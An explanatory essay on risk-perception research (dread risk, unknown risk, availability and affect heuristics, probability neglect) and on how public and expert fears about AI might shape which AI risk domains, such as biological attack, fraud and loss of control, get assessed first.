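# Dread, unfamiliarity and public fear in deciding which AI risks to assess

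## What are dread risk and unknown risk?

Risk perception is a field of psychology that studies how people judge hazards such as motor vehicles, pesticides, nuclear power and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Its best-known finding, from the 1970s, is that people's ratings of how risky something is only loosely follow its yearly death toll. Other features matter more to them, such as whether they dread the hazard, whether it could kill many people at once, and whether those exposed to it have any control. Psychologists sort most of these features into two groups, called dread risk and unknown risk.

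The finding is relevant to a practical problem in AI safety, which is how to decide which risks to assess first. AI might cause or enable many kinds of harm, such as biological attacks, cyberattacks, fraud and discrimination, and each kind is a risk domain. Governments, companies and outside testers need money, staff and testing time, together called assessment effort, to find out how dangerous AI systems are in a given domain. They have too little of it to cover every domain thoroughly.

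One basis for that decision is expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, one domain is certain to kill 1,000 people next year in scattered incidents, while another has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a single event that kills 10 million. Both have an expected harm of 1,000 deaths, so a ranking by expected harm alone ranks them equally. People may not treat them as equal, however, and this matters especially for mass-casualty scenarios, in which AI contributes to many deaths at once.

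Perception could affect the ranking of AI risks in three ways. The most obvious is public pressure. Voters write to legislators, newspapers cover the subject, and a ministry or a company tells its testers to assess whatever frightens people. Perception could also enter through the intuitions of the assessors, who may find some scenarios more gripping than others. Or an institution could openly decide to give the public's values some weight, for example by counting a death the victim could not avoid as worse than one whose risk the victim had accepted. All three could produce the same ranking, but an institution that wants to defend its ranking still needs to know which of them influenced it, because a weight it chose on purpose is easier to justify than one it introduced unintentionally.

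Experts assessing a new technology may have little data and have to rely partly on intuition. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) pointed out in *Facts vs. Fears* that assessors often have to draw up a fault tree, a diagram of the ways in which a system can fail, and use educated intuition to decide which branches to include. The researchers had shown students a fault tree for a car that will not start. Some students saw a version without three of the six main branches. They should have raised the share of failures assigned to "all other problems" from about 8% to 47%, but they only doubled it. Mechanics with some 15 years' experience did almost as badly. The researchers also described a test in which seven internationally known engineers estimated how high an embankment could go before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have an even chance of containing the true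 height, but none of the ranges contained it. In these studies, people overlooked missing causes and were overconfident. The results don't show whether dread influences experts' judgments, but they do suggest that something other than data could.

### How the method works

The standard way to measure these perceptions is the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate many hazards on many scales and a statistical procedure reduces the scales to a few factors. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues published the study that became the model for this work in 1978. They asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, food colouring, handguns and nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber closely repeated the study with an online sample in 2013, and *What makes risk acceptable* (2016)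 describes the procedure in detail.

Each respondent first judges either the benefits or the risks of all 30 items. Those who judge risk order the items by the risk of dying, give the least risky item a 10 and score the rest in proportion, so that a 20 means twice as risky. All respondents then say whether each item's present level of risk is acceptable and, if it is too high, how many times safer the item would have to become. Finally, they rate each item on nine scales from 1 to 7, including whether people take on the risk voluntarily and whether the hazard kills people one at a time or in large numbers at once. On the dread scale, they rate whether people have learned to live with the risk and can think about it reasonably calmly, or dread it "on the level of a gut reaction".

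The researchers then average all respondents' ratings of each hazard on each scale, which reduces thousands of judgements to one table covering 30 hazards and nine scales. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's table, nuclear power has a mean of 5.97 out of 7 for catastrophic potential (the capacity to kill many people in one event) and 5.28 for dread. The corresponding means for motor vehicles are 4.10 and 2.56.

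The columns of such a table overlap considerably. For instance, people tend to see the risks they run voluntarily as well known and controllable, so three of the scales partly repeat one another. Factor analysis uses this overlap to look for a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that could reproduce the nine columns with little loss. A scale's loading on a factor is the correlation between the two, a number between −1 and 1. The sum of a factor's nine squared loadings is the variance that the factor accounts for, out of a possible nine. In the 2013 data, that sum is 4.23 (47%) for unknown risk and 3.31 (37%) for dread risk.

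Finally, a weighted sum of each hazard's nine ratings gives its score on each factor. The two scores place the hazard on a map, with dread risk on one axis and unknown risk on the other.

The loadings from both studies, as Fox-Glassman and Weber give them, show what went into each factor:

| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Unknown, 1978 | Dread, 1978 | Unknown, 2013 | Dread, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
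| Immediate to delayed death | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Known to unknown, for those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Known to unknown, for science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | −0.83 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.88 |
| New to old | −0.87 | 0.14 | −0.88 | −0.31 |
| Chronic to catastrophic | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Common to dread | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
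| Certain not to be fatal to certain to be fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |
| Share of variance | 59% | 21% | 47% | 37% |

The 1978 factor loadings are less tidy than the textbook version of the theory. The dread scale loaded slightly more on what became the unknown factor (0.67) than on what became the dread factor (0.60), and the scale that loaded most on the dread factor was whether a mishap would be fatal. Fischhoff and his colleagues named their factors "technological risk" and "severity".

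The definitions in use today come from later studies with more hazards and more scales. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) mapped 81 hazards by 18 characteristics. There, dread risk combines a feeling of dread, lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. Unknown risk combines unobservability, newness, delayed effects and poor understanding, whether by science or by the people exposed. So dread risk is broader than the feeling of dread. A hazard can score high on it because it is uncontrollable and could kill thousands, even if the people rating it feel fairly calm about it.

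### What lay people and experts meant by "risk"

The researchers also asked college students, members of the Active Club and professional risk assessors to judge the 30 items. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, the club members ranked it eighth, and the experts, Slovic reported, ranked it 20th. The experts also ranked police work and mountain climbing as much less risky than the lay groups did, and electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays as riskier.

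The lay groups had a fair idea of how the hazards ranked by number of deaths, but they got the magnitudes wrong. A teaching sheet from the US Department of Energy, *Lesson 2 Background Notes*, gives the technical estimate of yearly American deaths from smoking as 150,000; the League members' typical answer was 6,900 and the students' was 2,400. In related experiments with 41 causes of death, Slovic and colleagues found that people usually knew which causes killed the most and the fewest people, but overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones.

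In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared expert and lay ratings of risk with technical estimates of yearly deaths, using the 25 hazards for which they could find such estimates. The experts' ratings were so close to the estimates that the experts seemed to treat "risk" as another word for annual fatalities. Lay ratings were only moderately related to the estimates. The League members' and students' ratings could be predicted almost perfectly from a combination of dread, lethality, and their own guesses at the death toll in a normal year and in a disastrous one. None of the nine characteristics was related to the experts' ratings.

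Almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected 100,000 deaths or more. The Reactor Safety Study, the large official assessment of the period, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it in a given year. *Rating the Risks* concludes that disaster potential explains much or all of the gap between experts and lay people over nuclear power, but little of it for most of the other hazards, where disasters play only a small part.

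Public judgments of risk can therefore differ from yearly death counts without differing from expected harm. Expected harm includes rare disasters, weighted by their probability, while a count of deaths in ordinary years leaves them out. The League members may have greatly overestimated the size of a nuclear disaster, or its likelihood (which the disaster question did not ask about), but the possibility of one does belong in an estimate of expected harm. The official figure was also open to dispute. The committee that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was certain that the study understated its margins of error, but could not tell by how much. Estimating expected harm is harder for AI, because a catastrophe that has never happened adds nothing to any count of past deaths. The experts of the 1970s could largely ignore dread because they had death tolls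 to rely on for most of the 30 items, so their example is weak evidence of how assessors behave without them.

Dread risk predicted what people wanted done about a hazard better than unknown risk did. Slovic found that the higher a hazard scored on dread risk, the more people wanted its risks reduced and the stricter the regulation they favoured. If that holds in general, dread risk is the more important factor to track wherever public pressure might determine which risks are assessed first.

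### How well the two factors have held up

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study and found much the same basic structure. Their 75 respondents ranked the 30 hazards by risk in much the same order as the League members had 35 years earlier (a rank correlation of 0.83). Two factors again accounted for most of the variance in the nine scales, 84% compared with 80% in the original study, and a third would have added only 6%. Dread had become more important relative to unknown risk, and the control scale now loaded mainly on dread. Individual hazards had also moved, so a hazard's position on the map is evidently not permanent, at least on the unknown axis. In 1978 nuclear power was far out on both axes, but by 2013 it ranked only tenth of 30 on unknown risk, although it was still the most dreaded hazard.

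Two of Fox-Glassman and Weber's results fit the usual account less well, and the first concerns unfamiliarity. Higher dread risk went with higher perceived risk, as expected, but higher unknown risk went with *lower* perceived risk, by about the same amount. The hazards that people considered riskiest (handguns, nuclear power, smoking and fire fighting) were dreaded and well understood. When Fox-Glassman and Weber entered the nine scales separately, newness did raise perceived risk, so the components of the unknown factor seem to have opposing effects. But with nine overlapping scales and only 30 hazards, the calculation cannot separate their effects reliably. In the same calculation, greater controllability also raised perceived risk, and neither dread nor severity had a significant effect of its own.

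The second result is that the link between perceived risk and the desire for more safety did not reappear in 2013. In 1978, the hazards with the highest perceived risk were also the ones people most wanted made safer, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in the two groups of respondents. In 2013 the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, too small to distinguish from zero. Handguns had the highest perceived risk in 2013, yet the average respondent thought their current level of risk was about acceptable. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that many of the hazards had become safer since 1978. The question may also have been a poor measure of what people wanted. Pilot respondents had found the task taxing, and the average answers implied that skiing should be between seven and twelve times safer, which is hard to take at face value. Still, the result matters because public pressure depends on people wanting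 the risks they perceive to be reduced.

Both studies were small. *Understanding the relationship between the perception of risks and benefits* (Chambers, 2022) contains the reviews of a planned replication. One reviewer, Toby Wise, remarked that nobody had yet made a well-powered or preregistered attempt to repeat the 1978 findings. He also noted that an analysis of averages has only as many data points as there are hazards, so a study of 14 hazards has 14 data points whether 50 people take part or 5,000.

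Two recent studies have added to the evidence, one mainly by surveying more people and the other mainly by covering more hazards. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, asked 382 people to rate 24 activities and technologies. Nine of these were new to the list and reflected contemporary concerns such as global warming and fake news. In the averaged ratings, they found the same two factors, dread risk and unknown risk.

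Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) studied many more hazards in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*. Their data set, the Basel Risk Norms, covers 1,004 sources of risk, including artificial intelligence. One sample of 1,506 people rated how risky or safe these were, and a separate sample of 2,360 people rated them on nine scales very similar to those of 1978. The average ratings on the nine scales predicted 81.8% of the variance in average perceived risk, when tested on risks that were not used to fit the model. This strongly supports the idea that these characteristics together capture most of what makes some things seem risky and others safe.

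The study by Hussain and colleagues gives weaker support for two factors. The 81.8% figure is for the nine scales used together. When the study reduced the scales to components (close relatives of factors), the first two explained almost 80% of the variance in the scales, much as in the older studies. But the first explained most of that, and the second explained only marginally more than the third, fourth or fifth. The first component looked like dread risk and had a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk. The second did not clearly match unknown risk, because some of the characteristics thought to make it up, such as newness and being unknown, were related at least as strongly to the first component. Across a thousand hazards, then, the study found one dominant dimension, in which dread is central, and several lesser ones.

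The number of factors also depends on what the researchers ask. Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2005), in *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions*, drew up 39 attributes of ecological hazards and had 125 lay people rate 83 hazards on subsets of those attributes. The averaged ratings gave six factors, among them impacts on ecosystems and impacts on humans. Researchers who use nine scales about how people die will not find a factor about wildlife. Similarly, a list of attributes written for power mowers and pesticides may miss features of AI that matter to people. Hussain and colleagues found signs of such gaps. When they added a statistical model of the words that people associate with each risk, the share of the variance they could predict rose from 81.8% to 91.0%.

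### Averages and individuals

Nearly all of these figures describe averages, which is the basis of the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg's best-known criticism of the paradigm. Averaging removes the disagreement between people, which inflates the share of variance that a model appears to explain.

Averaging people's ratings can greatly increase the share of variation that a model explains. Suppose, as an invented example, that hazards' average ratings have a variance of 1 and that individuals' ratings scatter around those averages with a variance of 4. A model that predicted every average perfectly would explain 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the variation in individual ratings. If the ratings were averaged over 75 people, the variance of the scatter would shrink to 4/75, about 0.05, and the same model would explain 95% of the variation.

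Real respondents disagree a good deal. Fox-Glassman and Weber measured agreement on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings) and found 0.37 for perceived risk, down from 0.50 among the League members, a more uniform group. They acknowledged that averages probably give a false impression of consistency within each person. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey compared averaged and individual ratings directly, and found only modest support in the individual ratings for the two factors they had confirmed in the averages.

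Averaging can also hide a pattern. Perceived risk and perceived benefit were unrelated in Fox-Glassman and Weber's averages, but Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey found a very strong inverse relationship within individual ratings: the more benefit a person saw in an activity, the less risk they saw. Averaging may not fully explain the difference, because the studies used different lists of activities and no respondent in the earlier study rated both risks and benefits, as every respondent in Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey's did.

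How much the objection matters depends on whose perceptions are in question. Averaged results are probably the right ones for understanding public pressure, because a legislature that hears from thousands of constituents responds to something like an average. But a team of assessors deciding which AI risks to test may have five members, and averages are a poor guide to what any five people will find alarming.

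Another doubt applies to both averages and individuals. Asking people how much they dread a hazard and then how risky they think it is may measure the same feeling twice. If so, dread would predict perceived risk only in the way that a temperature in Celsius predicts the same temperature in Fahrenheit.

Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, used ratings that Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had collected from 175 people in 1978 and 1979 to estimate which characteristics of 84 products, technologies and activities went with high dread and which with high perceived risk. The two ratings had different predictors, which suggests that they don't express a single feeling. The number of deaths that respondents expected in an average year was among the strongest predictors of perceived risk, with a standardised coefficient of 0.37, but had almost no bearing on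 dread, at 0.05. Catastrophic potential raised dread but not perceived risk.

Gregory and Mendelsohn overstated their findings when they concluded that expected deaths do not explain dread at all. When they recoded the ratings into three coarse categories as a check, expected deaths did predict dread, with a coefficient of 0.23, though the coefficient for perceived risk was much larger at 0.62. The ratings of dread and perceived risk overlap, but they do not measure the same thing.

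In the Basel Risk Norms, one group of people rated riskiness and another rated dread, so a single respondent's gloom about pesticides, for example, could not have raised both ratings, although a feeling shared by the whole population could have. To show that catastrophic potential by itself makes a hazard seem riskier, researchers would have to vary it while holding the death toll constant, which they cannot do with ratings of existing hazards.

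## How do people rate AI on these scales?

Most researchers who have applied the psychometric method to AI kept the general procedure but replaced the scales for dread and unfamiliarity with others, such as benefit or threat. There is therefore much more evidence on how risky people consider AI than on where it falls on the map of dread risk and unknown risk.

### AI as a single hazard

The study closest to the original method is *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT. The workers rated seven digital hazards from 1 to 7, first for overall risk and then on nine scales much like those of 1978. The researchers averaged five of the scales into a dread score and the other four into an unknown score.

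| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online credential theft | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI had by far the highest unknown score, but it came only fourth on dread, not far above the midpoint of the scale. Respondents considered it less risky than every other hazard on the list except ordinary internet browsing. They also disagreed more about how risky it was than about any other hazard.

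People who dreaded generative AI more tended to consider it riskier, with a correlation of 0.47, the highest for any of the seven hazards. Respondents' unknown scores had almost no relation to how risky they thought it was (−0.05). Fox-Glassman and Weber also found that unfamiliar hazards did not seem riskier overall, though they compared ratings across hazards, while Carbone and colleagues compared them across people.

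The comparison between AI and the other hazards is uneven, however. Phishing, malware and theft are things that go wrong, whereas the survey defined generative AI as a kind of software, with examples including ChatGPT and Copilot. Someone could consider ChatGPT fairly safe and still dread what a terrorist might do with a more capable system. Internet browsing is a fairer comparison because it is also an everyday activity, and generative AI scored higher than browsing on all three measures. The survey also replaced the usual question about catastrophic potential with one about how many people are exposed to the risk, so it didn't measure whether respondents thought AI could kill many people at once.

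The Basel Risk Norms do include that question, for both "artificial intelligence" and "nuclear energy". But Hussain and colleagues analysed all the items together and gave no separate scores for these two in their article, so we can't tell from it whether people dread AI as much as nuclear energy. The scores would in any case be a baseline rather than a current measure, because the researchers finished collecting ratings on 10 October 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT.

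### Particular uses and harms

A single rating of "AI" has to cover film recommendations as well as autonomous weapons. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, avoided this problem by writing 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. They recruited 1,100 people as a representative sample of the German population, and each person rated a random 15 of the statements, which gave about 230 ratings per statement. The respondents said how likely each development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they found it overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. These are some of the averages:

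| Statement | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse AI | 67.7 | 68.4 | −27.0 | −66.1 |
| AI supervises our private life | 55.6 | 67.1 | −27.6 | −50.6 |
| AI determines warfare | 23.8 | 66.4 | −23.0 | −50.6 |
| AI administers justice | −28.7 | 64.6 | −26.0 | −43.3 |
| AI decides on hiring and dismissals | 24.5 | 58.0 | −29.7 | −45.5 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | 18.1 | 57.2 | −23.8 | −45.8 |
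| AI destroys many jobs | 45.7 | 48.7 | −13.6 | −33.5 |
| AI destroys humanity | −19.8 | 42.3 | −29.4 | −43.4 |
| AI favours certain groups | 13.0 | 38.2 | −21.2 | −32.5 |
| AI carries out medical diagnoses | 47.0 | 20.9 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

The respondents saw some risk in nearly everything. The average risk rating was 34.7, and only three statements scored below zero, including the one that AI would be humorous. Surprisingly, they rated the destruction of humanity at 42.3, almost the same as AI deciding who gets an important loan (42.1). They did think the destruction of humanity fairly unlikely, but they thought AI judges even less likely and rated them much riskier. Perhaps they found it easier to imagine being personally harmed by a court than by human extinction. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that they know little about why respondents rated individual topics as they did.

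Perceived benefit and perceived risk together accounted for 96.4% of the variance in overall value across the 71 statements. Benefit had the larger standardised coefficient, at +0.71 compared with −0.50 for risk. If two statements were rated equally risky but one was rated a standard deviation more beneficial, its value was on average 0.71 standard deviations higher. Averaging the ratings inflates the 96.4%, and the same people gave all the ratings on adjacent scales. But the larger coefficient for benefit suggests that people who dislike a use of AI may dislike it at least as much for seeming useless as for seeming dangerous.

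Expected likelihood, by contrast, was not significantly correlated with overall value (0.05) or perceived risk (0.15). Neither result shows that people ignore probability when they judge AI. People can reasonably call a disaster terrible however unlikely they think it is, so value need not depend on likelihood. Perceived risk should depend on likelihood for harms, but the 71 statements also include benefits, and people who think AI is more likely to improve our health have no reason to consider it riskier.

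The published averages look quite different for statements that describe plainly bad outcomes, such as criminal misuse, job losses, loneliness and the destruction of humanity. Across about 15 of these, likelihood and risk correlate at roughly 0.6 to 0.8, depending on which are counted. This is a rough calculation on a small selection, but it suggests that people do consider a harm from AI riskier the more likely they think it is.

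### Who makes the decision

Several of the statements rated as high risk describe AI making decisions about people. The German respondents rated AI that carries out medical diagnoses at 20.9 for risk, but AI that decides on treatments at 45.9. When Brauner and colleagues asked them to choose the main aim of AI governance, 45.3% chose human control and supervision. Transparency came next with 13.0%, and only 4.8% chose diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.

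An earlier survey measured the effect of control more directly. In *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020) asked 891 members of a German online panel how threatening they found AI that recognises, predicts, recommends or decides. Each person considered one of three settings and answered on a scale from 1 to 5. In medicine, AI that recommends a treatment scored 2.30, while AI that decides on one scored 4.02. The score rose from 3.21 to 4.44 for hiring and from 3.10 to 4.14 for loans. The panel was unusually well educated and answered in 2019, so the levels may not apply to the general public today, but the difference between recommending and deciding is more informative because it was large in all three settings. Kieslich and colleagues point out that a person still has control when AI only recommends. Lack of control is a component of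 dread risk, so this is some of the best evidence that part of the dread factor affects how people see AI.

Kieslich and colleagues designed their scale partly in response to an older American one, whose four questions cover robots that act on their own, robots that replace workers, AI in general, and people who trust AI to do work. About a quarter of Americans had heightened fear on that scale, but a high score could reflect fear of unemployment or fear of killer robots.

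Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society*, had 399 people in the United States and Britain rate 25 AI applications for social risk and social value. In the reported results, chatbots for political propaganda ranked as the most valuable to society and among the least risky, while automatic translation was among the riskier applications. Gabbiadini and colleagues suggest that people may not understand what propaganda chatbots can do. The results would make more sense if the labels for risk and value had been swapped. Nothing in the article confirms this, but the ranking is too doubtful to rely on.

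### Differences between groups of people

People who worry about one harm from AI also tend to worry about the others. When Clearer Thinking, a research organisation, asked people about 16 concerns, from job losses to plagiarism, a factor analysis found one strongly dominant factor. This is compatible with the large differences between statements in the German survey, because a pessimist and an optimist may both rank criminal misuse above biased hiring, even though the pessimist gives both higher scores. So a person's answer about "AI" may be a good guide to how worried they are in general, but it is little help in telling which harm worries them most.

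AI researchers are generally less worried than the public. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared how 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public rated the same 71 statements. The experts thought the developments described were more likely, less risky and more beneficial, and they gave risk less weight relative to benefit. The two groups agreed fairly well about criminal misuse and medical diagnoses, but not about AI in courts and politics.

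This gap resembles the one over nuclear power in the 1970s, but the AI experts study or build the technology they rated and have no death tolls to check their ratings against. So the gap in AI ratings doesn't show which group is closer to the truth.

There is less evidence on differences between countries. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared convenience samples of 52 people in Germany and 60 in China. The Chinese respondents were more optimistic, and risk and benefit affected their overall judgments about equally (coefficients of −0.46 and +0.48). Benefit affected the Germans' judgments much more than risk did (+0.72 and −0.34). The large German survey had a very similar coefficient for benefit but a stronger one for risk (−0.50). The two German samples therefore differ more on the weight of risk than the German and Chinese samples in this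 study do, so only the difference over benefit deserves much attention.

### Where the risk domains would probably fall

None of these studies had people rate AI-assisted biological attack, cyberattack, loss of control, fraud and discrimination on the same scales for dread and unknown risk. No other study seems to have done so, although a small one would be easy to miss. The positions suggested here are inferences from similar hazards and from the wording of the scales, and a survey could prove them wrong.

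Biological attack is the easiest AI risk to place on Slovic's map, where nerve gas accidents were among the more dreaded hazards and DNA technology was among the least known. A pathogen made with the help of AI would have features of both, so it would probably score high on both dread and unfamiliarity. It could kill large numbers of people who had no choice about their exposure, and it would be new, invisible and slow to cause symptoms. The attack would also be deliberate, unlike a nerve gas accident, but none of the nine standard scales measures intent.

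Going by the definitions, loss of control should score even higher, because it is uncontrollable by description, its worst versions would kill everyone, and scientists disagree about how it would happen. But the German ratings give reason to doubt this. High dread usually goes with high perceived risk, yet the respondents rated the risk from loss of control lower than the risk from AI judges, and the risk of humanity's destruction much lower. They may have thought these outcomes improbable, or they may dread them less than the definitions imply.

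Fraud probably belongs near phishing and identity theft, which the Italian workers placed in the middle of the dread scale and fairly low on the unknown scale. People are already familiar with losing money to swindlers, even if cloned voices on the telephone are new. The same workers rated the overall risk of both phishing and identity theft above 6 out of 7, so people may consider a harm very risky without finding it especially dreadful or strange.

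People would probably rate some kinds of cyberattack much higher on the dread scale than others. Password theft would rate close to fraud, while an attack that shut down hospitals or a power grid could kill people and would rate closer to a biological attack. A survey question about "cyberattacks" in general would average the two.

Discrimination is the hardest to place, because the scales suit hazards that kill. It makes little sense to ask whether death from a biased hiring system is immediate or delayed. Discrimination would score low on fatality and catastrophic potential, but its victims don't choose it and may never find out about it, which would raise its score on other scales. It is also unfair, which is part of Slovic's broader definition of dread risk but isn't measured by the original nine scales. My best guess is that it would score low on dread and moderately high on unknown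 risk, though a low dread score could understate how much people object to it.

Two axes may also be too few. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) reports that, for half of the hazards studied, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor, separate from dread and unknown risk. If the same is true of AI, discrimination by AI and loss of control over AI could both score high on that third factor, even though discrimination might cause no deaths and loss of control might kill everyone. A two-axis map would place them far apart and hide this similarity.

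## When does fear raise or lower the weight of a rare catastrophe?

Psychometric ratings show which hazards people fear, but not how much weight a frightened person gives to a rare disaster. Fear can raise that weight far above what the probability justifies. People also overlook rare disasters entirely, and psychologists trace both errors to some of the same habits of thought.

### Deaths that come easily to mind

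One of these habits is the availability heuristic, judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, tested it with questions unrelated to danger. They asked 152 people whether the letters K, L, N, R and V appear more often as the first letter of an English word or as the third. All five are more common in third place, but words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place, like "ask". Of the 152 people, 105 chose the first position for most of the letters. Offering money for accuracy made no difference.

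In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman played people a list of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 listeners who judged which sex had more names, 80 wrongly picked the sex with the famous names.

The letter result has held up. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one repeat of the experiment, which Ebersole and colleagues published in 2016. Their roughly 2,900 participants made the same mistake, by an average of half a standard deviation. The explanation is less secure, because some later experiments on letters fit better with a simpler idea, that people have a rough sense of the true frequencies but pull their estimates towards the average.

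Both explanations matter for causes of death. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, told a group of students that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the yearly deaths from 40 other causes. These are some of the averages (geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme answers):

| Cause of death | Actual yearly deaths | Students' estimate |
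|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 |
| Floods | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

Some of the error comes from a general tendency to overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones, however dramatic they are. The students switched from overestimating to underestimating at about 800 deaths a year. Comparing causes with similar death tolls removes most of this effect. Lightning killed slightly more people than tornadoes, but the students' estimate for tornadoes was more than five times as high.

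Tornadoes often kill several people at once, which lightning rarely does, and they get more attention. Lichtenstein and colleagues went through 184 days of the local newspaper in Eugene, Oregon, and counted 36 reported deaths from tornadoes and one from lightning. The newspaper reported 278 deaths from homicide and only 29 from suicide, although suicide killed about 30% more Americans than homicide did. It reported no deaths from diabetes.

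The number of deaths the newspaper reported from each cause correlated at nearly 0.6 with how far people overestimated that cause relative to others of similar frequency. The number of people a cause kills at a time correlated more weakly with this overestimation, at 0.29 in one group of students and 0.40 in another. But very few of the 41 causes kill more than one person at a time, so the study was poorly suited to measuring the effect of catastrophes. The correlations also don't prove that newspapers caused the errors, because dramatic deaths may attract both editors and readers.

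Laboratory studies gave some reason to expect people to underestimate deaths from catastrophes. People think a word has appeared more often in a list if its repetitions are spread out than if they come together. If the same holds for deaths, a thousand in one disaster should leave a weaker impression than a thousand separate ones. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that disasters are different because they are sensational, unlike repeated words in a list.

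Warning people about availability bias did not help. Lichtenstein and colleagues told 30 students how publicity and memorable details distort such estimates, and asked them to avoid being influenced. The students did no better than others who had not been warned. In a second attempt, the researchers showed people earlier wrong answers and asked for better ones. On average, people who had read about the bias brought 53.8% of the answers closer to the truth, compared with 52.4% for people who had not. People who assess AI risks therefore can't assume that knowing about the bias protects them from it.

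### Feelings in place of probabilities

People may also judge a thing's risks and benefits by the good or bad feeling it evokes, instead of searching for examples. This habit is called the affect heuristic. Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic reported in 1994 that people who like a technology tend to rate its benefits high and its risks low, while people who dislike it do the reverse. But a technology can be high in both risk and benefit, and people keep using some dangerous technologies because they are so useful.

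Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested this idea experimentally in 2000. When people had to answer quickly, which left less time for analysis, the inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit became stronger. Telling people about a technology's benefits also changed how risky many of them thought it was. This heuristic can therefore raise or lower the weight people give a catastrophe, depending on whether they like the technology that might cause it.

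Feelings may also respond too little to probability. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) criticised theories of choice for assuming that people weigh each outcome's desirability by its likelihood, roughly as in an expected-value calculation, with no separate role for emotion. In one experiment from the 1970s, people waiting for an electric shock had much the same heart rate whether its chance was 50% or 100%. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "probability neglect" for reacting to how bad an outcome is while largely ignoring how likely it is.

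Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, measured this effect. The typical participant would pay $10 to avoid a 99% chance of a painful shock and $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the same shock. To avoid losing $20, the typical participant would pay $18 at a 99% chance and $1 at a 1% chance. Lowering the probability from 99% to 1% thus reduced the price by 94% for the money but only 30% for the shock, so people came close to ignoring the probability of a shock.

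Rottenstreich and Hsee found the same effect with pleasant outcomes. People preferred a prize with little emotional appeal to one with a lot when they were certain to get whichever they chose, but preferred the more appealing prize when the chance of winning was low.

Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, looked for probability neglect within individuals. Forty students in Basel first said how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects of a medicine. They then repeatedly chose between two drugs. They also made the same choices with money, where they risked losing the amounts they had named instead of suffering the side effects.

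For example, a student might be willing to pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. If drug A has a 15% chance of causing fever and drug B a 10% chance of causing insomnia, the expected loss is 3 francs for drug A and 2.50 francs for drug B. Drug B is the better choice on that calculation, but a student who compares only the side effects will choose drug A.

The students chose the option with the better expected value 61.0% of the time when money was at stake and 49.4% of the time when the outcomes were side effects. On average, they reversed 46.4% of their choices between the two versions. Some of these reversals must have occurred because people don't always answer the same question the same way. Pachur and colleagues had also designed the problems to make the two ways of choosing disagree, so the reversal rate is a poor guide to everyday decisions. But in another of their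 experiments, people paid less attention to the probabilities when the outcomes were more emotional, as probability neglect predicts.

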